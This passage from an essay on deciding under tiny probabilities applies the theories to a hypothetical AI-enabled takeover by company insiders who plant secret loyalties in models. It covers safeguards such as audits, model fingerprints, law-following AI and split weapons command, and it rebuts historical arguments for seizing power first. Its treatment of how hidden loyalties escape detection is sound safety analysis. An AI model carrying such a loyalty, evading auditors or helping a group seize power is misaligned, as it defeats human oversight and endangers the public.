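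A ceiling has strange results for very large populations. With the formula above, saving a trillion people for certain is better than a 99 per cent chance of saving any number of people, however large. The value of saving a life also depends on how many good lives there are elsewhere. If a trillion happy people already lived in other galaxies, and we included them in n, saving one more life here would be worth about a ten-thousandth as much as it would be without them. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping people out of extreme poverty could become trivial because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

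They also show that a ceiling can itself encourage long shots. In one example, a utopia has good records of an equally happy past, but there is a slight chance that an earlier generation falsified them. If the records are right, the world is already close to the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. The rule may therefore recommend a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the records were falsified.

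Because a takeover is a loss, the rule also needs a floor, a limit to how bad things can get. A floor is harder to defend than a ceiling. Extra happy years may eventually add little to a life that already has ten billion of them, but another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less because many came before it.

### Weighting outcomes by risk

Ordinary expected utility treats a 1 per cent chance as worth exactly a hundredth of the prize. Lara Buchak, a philosopher, thinks that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than this. In Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, the value of an option with one good and one bad outcome is:

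value = u(bad) + r(p) × (u(good) − u(bad))

Here u is the utility of an outcome, p is the probability of the good outcome, and r is a function expressing the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance of the good outcome a weight of only 25%.

With r(p) = p², caution roughly doubles the weight of a takeover by the insiders. The chance of avoiding one is 0.999, which counts as 0.998, so the takeover gets a weight of 0.002 instead of 0.001. The programme raises the chance of avoiding it to 0.99901, and that improvement of 0.00001 counts as about 0.00002.

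But the same attitude can make reducing the risk of a catastrophe matter much less. If a takeover were almost certain, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of escape, an equal improvement of 1 in 100,000 in that chance would count for about a five-hundredth of its actual size. Risk-averse people therefore put more weight on keeping an unlikely disaster unlikely, and less on trying to escape a likely one when the odds are poor.

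The result also depends on what the cautious person is trying to improve. A donor might care less about how the world turns out than about whether their own money achieves anything. For that donor, the programme is a gamble with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and squaring that gives 1 in 10 billion. Even with 100 billion lives at stake, the programme would be worth only ten lives, far below the charities' 20,000. Tarsney argues that we should ultimately care about how things turn out, not about the difference we make. That seems right for a funder whose purpose is to reduce the risk, even if many donors want to know that they personally helped.

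Risk weighting doesn't prevent fanaticism by itself. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, r(p) is above zero for any positive probability, so a large enough prize can always make up for a tiny probability unless utility has a ceiling. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2020) answers two other critics of the theory, Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who argue that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Briggs adds that users of the theory lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak rejects their conclusions but accepts that the theory has some drawbacks.

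### Stochastic dominance as the only rule

Wilkinson took the idea of background uncertainty from Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which used it for a different purpose. Tarsney proposes that rationality requires only that we never choose an option that another one stochastically dominates. If we were certain about the rest of the universe, we could refuse the mugger under this rule, because paying him wouldn't dominate keeping the money. But with enough uncertainty, the rule requires many of the same choices as maximizing expected value.

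The amount needed is easy to estimate for a Cauchy distribution. If the possible prize is large enough, the gamble dominates once the spread, measured from the middle of the curve to the point that leaves a quarter of the probability beyond it, is at least:

spread needed = sure good ÷ probability of the prize

For the programme this is 20,000 ÷ (1/100,000), or 2 billion lives. A $1,000 gift has a 1 in 10 billion chance of making the difference and would save 0.2 lives through the charities, so the answer is again 2 billion. The rule treats small donors and large funders alike. Two billion lives is a modest amount of uncertainty for anyone who doesn't know how many inhabited planets there are. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that our uncertainty is wide enough for probabilities down to at least 1 in a billion, and probably much lower.

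As the probability falls further, the uncertainty must be wider for one option to dominate. Eventually no reasonable uncertainty is wide enough, and the rule permits either choice. This result is attractive because most people want small risks to count without having to act on every tiny chance of an enormous payoff. But it depends on extreme values being fairly likely. Under a normal distribution, they are so rare that neither option dominates.

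Another problem is that the right choice can depend on our ignorance of distant places. If astronomers learned exactly how much value the rest of the universe contains, the donor would be free to ignore the programme, even though the discovery has nothing to do with AI companies. The rule also gives no guidance on many ordinary gambles in which neither option dominates. Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because the theory doesn't rank either a safe option or a fanatical bet above the other.

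### The rules applied to the running case

The table shows how much weight each rule gives to a takeover, to the programme's effect on its probability and to one donor's share of that effect. The thresholds, ceiling and risk function are illustrative. The stakes are 100 billion lives, which includes future generations.

| Rule | The takeover (1 in 1,000) | The programme (1 in 100,000) | A $1,000 gift (1 in 10 billion) |
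|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited expected value | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight |
| Ignore effects smaller than 1 in a million | Full weight | Full weight | Zero |
| Ignore outcomes less likely than 1 in a million | Full weight | Full weight | Full weight |
| Ceiling of 10 billion lives | Full probability, stakes cut to 9.1 billion lives | The same | The same |
| Risk-weighted, judging how the world turns out | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 billion |
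| Risk-weighted, judging the difference made | 1 in a million, if someone could remove the whole risk | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Stochastic dominance | No weight of its own, since the rule only compares options | Beats the charities if background uncertainty is wide enough | The same |

The second row shows the main problem with a threshold. A gift of $10 million counts because it lowers the chance of a takeover by exactly 1 in a million, but a gift of $9.9 million is treated as worthless. Under the same rule, small donors should each refuse to give, but if they pooled their money first, a fund manager with the same threshold should spend it on the programme, even though the money would do the same good either way.

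A discounter can avoid this by applying the threshold to the probability of the takeover itself, as in the third row. Tarsney distinguishes a small probability from a small change in a larger one. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Likewise, a $1,000 gift lowers the chance of a takeover from 0.001 to 0.0009999999. Both probabilities are far above the threshold, so the gift counts in full.

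But then the threshold no longer blocks the arguments it was meant to. A project that lowered the chance of a takeover by 1 in 10³⁰ would also count in full, and with large enough stakes it would rank above the health charities. Tarsney thinks nearly every practical case is like this, because people who work on such risks are almost always shifting a probability that is already well above zero. A discounter must therefore choose between a rule under which small donors should give nothing and one that does little to prevent fanaticism.

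For the running case, the size of the stakes matters more than the choice between most of these rules. With a ceiling of 10 billion lives, the programme is worth about 91,000 lives, well above the charities' 20,000. With a ceiling of 1 billion, it is worth 9,900, and the charities do better. The break-even ceiling is slightly above 2 billion. A donor can therefore start with plain expected value and then see how low a ceiling would change the decision. The American agency counts only the equivalent of 4 million lives among Americans alive today, so neither ceiling affects its result. Its programme passes under every rule that ranks the options except the one that squares the chance of making a difference.

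Beckstead and Thomas show that someone who can't decide between the rules won't settle the matter by averaging them, with each weighted by how convincing it is. Suppose a donor is 99 per cent sure that value has a ceiling and 1 per cent sure that it has none. One per cent of an unlimited value is still unlimited, so when the stakes are large enough the donor acts like a fanatic. They mention an alternative that other philosophers defend, which is to follow the theory you find most likely. That avoids the problem, but a donor who is 51 per cent confident in one rule would then ignore the other 49 per cent.

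## Acting on the result, and the temptation to take power first

A decision-maker who has chosen a rule can turn a probability into a budget. Suppose again that a takeover would be as bad for people alive today as 100 million deaths, and that the American agency and the donor will pay as much per life as before. The agency counts only Americans. The table shows the most each could justify spending on a measure that removes 1 per cent of the risk.

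| Chance of a takeover | Agency | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | $12 billion | $150 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $400 million | $5 million |
| 1 in a billion | $400 | $5 |

If its probability is a few per cent, the scenario justifies laws and large budgets. A law that reduced American economic output by 0.1 per cent, about $30 billion a year, would cost $450 billion over fifteen years. Eliminating a 3 per cent risk would be worth $1.2 trillion to the agency, so the law would be worth passing if it removed about two-fifths of that risk.

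At 1 in 1,000, removing the whole risk is worth only $40 billion, and no law that expensive would pass the test. Cheap safeguards still would, especially those with other benefits. Auditors looking for secret loyalties may also find unintended aims, and security against a company's own executives also makes theft harder. But the estimate for the running case could be wrong by a factor of ten, so legislators have good reason to draft stricter laws now and hold them ready.

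At 1 in a billion, the agency couldn't justify paying for a single meeting and should only watch for new evidence. A donor who counts future generations, and so puts the stakes at 100 billion lives, would multiply the last column by 1,000, but the bottom figure would still be only $5,000.

### What the proposed safeguards would change

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most detailed proposals in their coup report for Forethought. They want companies to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty. The rule against secret loyalties is necessary because inserting one may be legal. They also say that no single person in the armed forces should be able to command enough autonomous weapons for a coup. Orders could pass through many officers who each control a few machines, or take effect only after several people approve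 them. Armies should also buy from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, so that one hidden loyalty can't spread through the whole force.

These rules would restore some of the protection that comes from people being able to refuse to take part in a coup. They are hard to write, because the law is often unclear when officials disagree about it, and much of the preparation for a coup looks like lobbying or ordinary security work. An AI system may not recognize such preparation from a single conversation, so Forethought also wants companies to log how people use their systems and review the logs. Rules that are too cautious would make the systems less useful, which would give a leader an excuse to remove the rules.

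Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to the inside of the model, its training data and ideally the full history of its code, so that they can find secret loyalties. Companies could also divide development between separate teams and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, which would show if anyone had altered it. These measures would make the twenty insiders more likely to be discovered. If the yearly chance of discovery rose from 20 to 40 per cent, their chance of staying hidden for five years would fall from 33 to 8 per cent. The measures would also slow research, since staff retrain models constantly, and increase the danger that commercial secrets leak.

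Sharing access would remove the insiders' main advantage. Forethought would share different abilities with different people:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategic planning | Usually the public |
| Finding software flaws | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
| AI research | The company's employees and auditors |
| Weapons design | Several government bodies that oversee one another |

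Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, suggests two simpler rules. A company would have to sell outsiders any model it uses internally, and it would have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. Outside inspectors would check that companies follow both rules. Cotra prefers these rules to keeping several companies evenly matched, because a close race leaves less time to make AI safe and is hard to arrange.

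The first rule would end the insiders' exclusive access to their best model and let rivals learn from its outputs. The company would still have an advantage over its customers because it could run far more copies on its own chips. The second rule would work better against a chief executive than against a head of government who can change the law or appoint the people who interpret it.

Wider access also helps attackers. Suppose that releasing a model removes a tenth of the 1-in-1,000 risk. With 100 million lives at stake, that saves an expected 10,000 lives. If the release also raises the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one percentage point, it causes an expected 10,000 deaths, which cancels the benefit. This is why Forethought would give defenders access to dangerous abilities before everyone else. Cotra's rule has no such delay and would need one for models that could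 do serious damage.

Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, argues for broad access because he considers concentrated power the greater danger. He thinks defenders everywhere need good AI and developers should use one another's systems as checks. He expects software defence to win in the long run, but concedes that attackers have a temporary advantage and that intrusions will get worse in the near term. He would reconsider if a single model could pose a material risk of extinction. His position is reasonable for most models, but it doesn't settle what to do about the few that could help someone seize power or kill large numbers of people.

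A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, can change only if both sides agree. It also thinks many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, even safeguards that someone could break with effort would prevent many attempts.

### Proposals to conquer first

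People who fear a takeover and think it likely can also be tempted to attempt one themselves. A group that trusts itself may decide that if somebody is going to take over, it should be them.

Yudkowsky openly argued for taking power first on 1 September 1999, in another thread on the mailing list where he and Hanson were debating small labs. He wrote that once Zyvex, a small American company, had nanotechnology, he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world" so that nobody else could get the technology. He added that someone should have done the same with nuclear weapons. He argued that if the "good guys" refused each time a powerful new weapon appeared, a bad guy would eventually do it first. He did not think Zyvex had the resources to do it.

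The fullest reply came the next day from a member who used the name den Otter. Den Otter thought an American attempt at conquest after 1945 would most likely have ended in nuclear holocaust, because the United States had few bombs left and the Soviet army could have held out until the Soviets had bombs of their own. Even if America had won, den Otter argued, it would probably have become a nasty dictatorship, hated everywhere and eventually using nuclear weapons against uprisings. Den Otter also pointed out that destroying the world is much easier than setting up a stable empire. The American records described earlier support the military part of this reply. Another member, a chip-company employee called Mark, was most afraid of people who would risk a nanotechnology war to prevent one.

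Yudkowsky was nineteen, a fact Bradbury (1999) had put in the title of a post that August. He later told readers of his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he does not share.

Between 1945 and 1948 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell repeatedly proposed using the American nuclear monopoly to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy or join a world government. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, quotes a December 1947 speech in which Russell suggested forming an alliance powerful enough to tell the Soviet Union to join or face war. Russell was inclined to think Moscow would give in. If it didn't, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government. By May 1948 he was less hopeful, and wrote in a private letter that he did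 not think the Russians would yield without war.

Scholars still disagree about what to call this. Perkins considers it a conditional form of preventive war, less warlike than critics claim because Russell usually expected the threat to work. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that threatening war to prevent it isn't advocating war. He contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly asked those who would bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow why they shouldn't do it today. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war.

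The distinction matters more for Russell's reputation than for judging the policy. Russell later said that you can't make a threat unless you are prepared to have your bluff called. A threat with an 80 per cent chance of working therefore carries a 20 per cent chance of war. Russell also misjudged the odds. In 1948 he thought coexistence between the two blocs was unlikely and Russia's return to capitalism highly improbable, but both happened.

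The American government formally rejected preventive war in a 1950 policy document, NSC-68. It expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant, and thought a satisfactory international order would be hard to create afterwards.

Russell changed his policy once both sides had hydrogen bombs. He and Albert Einstein, who had disagreed about the Soviet Union in 1947, worked together again in 1955, as Blitz describes elsewhere. But Russell did not conclude that his earlier policy had been wrong. The Spectator (1996) reports that when he was asked on the BBC in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

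### Where the reasoning fails

People who want power are poor judges of whether they should have it. Yudkowsky himself made this case in an October 2008 essay that *[SEQ RERUN] Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* summarizes. He argued that humans run on "corrupted hardware", so an act may seem to benefit others when it does not. People should therefore keep to a rule against seizing power even when breaking it seems to be for the common good.

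Some arithmetic shows why such a rule can beat case-by-case judgement. Suppose that a group's taking power would really make the world better in 1 case in 100. Groups recognize such cases 90 per cent of the time, but also reach the same conclusion in 10 per cent of the other cases. The chance that a group is right when it decides to take power is:

0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083

Eleven times out of twelve, the group would be wrong. Feeling certain doesn't help unless the groups that are wrong feel less certain.

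Rivals can follow the same argument. In the 1999 thread, Yudkowsky and den Otter each regarded the other as the danger. Den Otter thought Yudkowsky's plan to build AI threatened everyone's survival, and also that sabotaging each other's projects would probably get everyone killed. If ten groups each believe they are the most trustworthy, at least nine are mistaken. A group that announces it will take power before someone worse does also gives the others a reason to move sooner.

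Even groups with good motives will act too often if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want the common good and each judge separately whether some initiative would help. Their errors are random, and some guess too high. If the initiative is in fact harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one person overestimates it badly enough. With N people, each with a chance p of making that mistake, the formula is the one Grimes used for leaks in a single year:

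P(at least one acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten groups could each attempt a takeover in the coming decades, every attempt would do harm, and each group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

| Number of groups | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 15.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 82% |
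| 20 | 18% | 64% | 97% |

The last column matches an example in the paper, in which the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates. The formula assumes the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed argument, the chance that at least one acted would be closer to the chance for a single group, but all of them might act at once.

One of the paper's historical cases closely resembles the argument for taking power first. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could produce a chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance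 that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence, defer to the group, or require a larger apparent benefit before acting when more people could act. Plotters who need secrecy can't easily pool evidence with outsiders.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that people who acted alone have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. The objection is a good reason not to discourage whistleblowers, who also act alone. But an employee who exposes a plot leaves others free to investigate and disagree, whereas a group that takes over the world removes everyone else's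 ability to correct its mistakes.

### The best case for acting first, and the answer to it

Yudkowsky gave the best defence of conquest in his reply to Mark. People can join forces against anyone who starts a fight with ordinary weapons, but he argued that the first to use force with nanotechnology might be able to wipe out everyone else. He said the technology would keep spreading until it reached somebody willing to hold the world hostage, so whoever had it first would be responsible for stopping the spread by any means necessary. If he was right about the technology, waiting would also be dangerous, and pointing out that power corrupts isn't enough to answer him.

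The comparison still depends on how well the group would rule. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone worse takes over if a well-meaning group waits. If it acts, it has an even chance of success, and a failed attempt raises the danger to 30 per cent by starting a conflict. Let b be the chance that the group, once in power, turns out as bad as the people it feared:

chance of a bad outcome if it acts = 0.5 × b + 0.5 × 0.3

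This is below 20 per cent only if b is below 10 per cent. The group would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that it and whoever inherited its power would rule well, and no small group has good evidence for that much confidence.

A group with a large lead could also warn its government, let outsiders inspect its systems or help others build defences. If those steps cut the danger from 20 to 10 per cent, they would be better than attempting a takeover, even if the group would rule perfectly, because failed attempts alone contribute 15 per cent. The nuclear case also counts against the claim that someone worse will inevitably conquer the world, since no country with the bomb has done so, though that may be partly luck.

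### Signs that should change the estimate

An assessor can attach observable signs to each step of the four-step estimate for the running case.

| Step | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Sole use of AI well ahead | One company pulls far ahead, or keeps its best models to itself for longer | Several companies stay within months of each other, and outsiders can use or inspect internal models |
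| Lead is enough | Autonomous weapons become a decisive share of armies, mostly from one supplier | Human crews remain, or armies split orders and supply among many people |
| They try | Leaders demand AI that obeys them personally, or remove limits on their own access | Companies and governments accept rules that bind their own leaders |
| Nobody stops them | Auditors miss loyalties that test teams have planted, or companies refuse them access | Auditors find nearly all of them, and staff can report safely to outsiders |

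If one supplier came to dominate autonomous weapons, an assessor might raise the chance that the lead is enough from 0.2 to 0.5, which would raise the overall estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. If auditors reliably found planted loyalties, the chance that nobody stops the plot might fall from 0.1 to 0.03, which would lower the estimate to about 1 in 3,300. A government plan to merge the leading AI projects would be a reason to raise the estimates for several steps at once, since it would leave fewer independent developers to check the merged project's systems. The merger might still reduce other dangers by slowing the race or improving security against theft.

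A year without warning signs is reassuring only if someone could have seen them. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a small chance that a plot is already under way. If outsiders would notice such a plot one time in ten, a year without warning signs should lower that chance by only about a tenth, compared with about nine-tenths if they would notice it nine times in ten.
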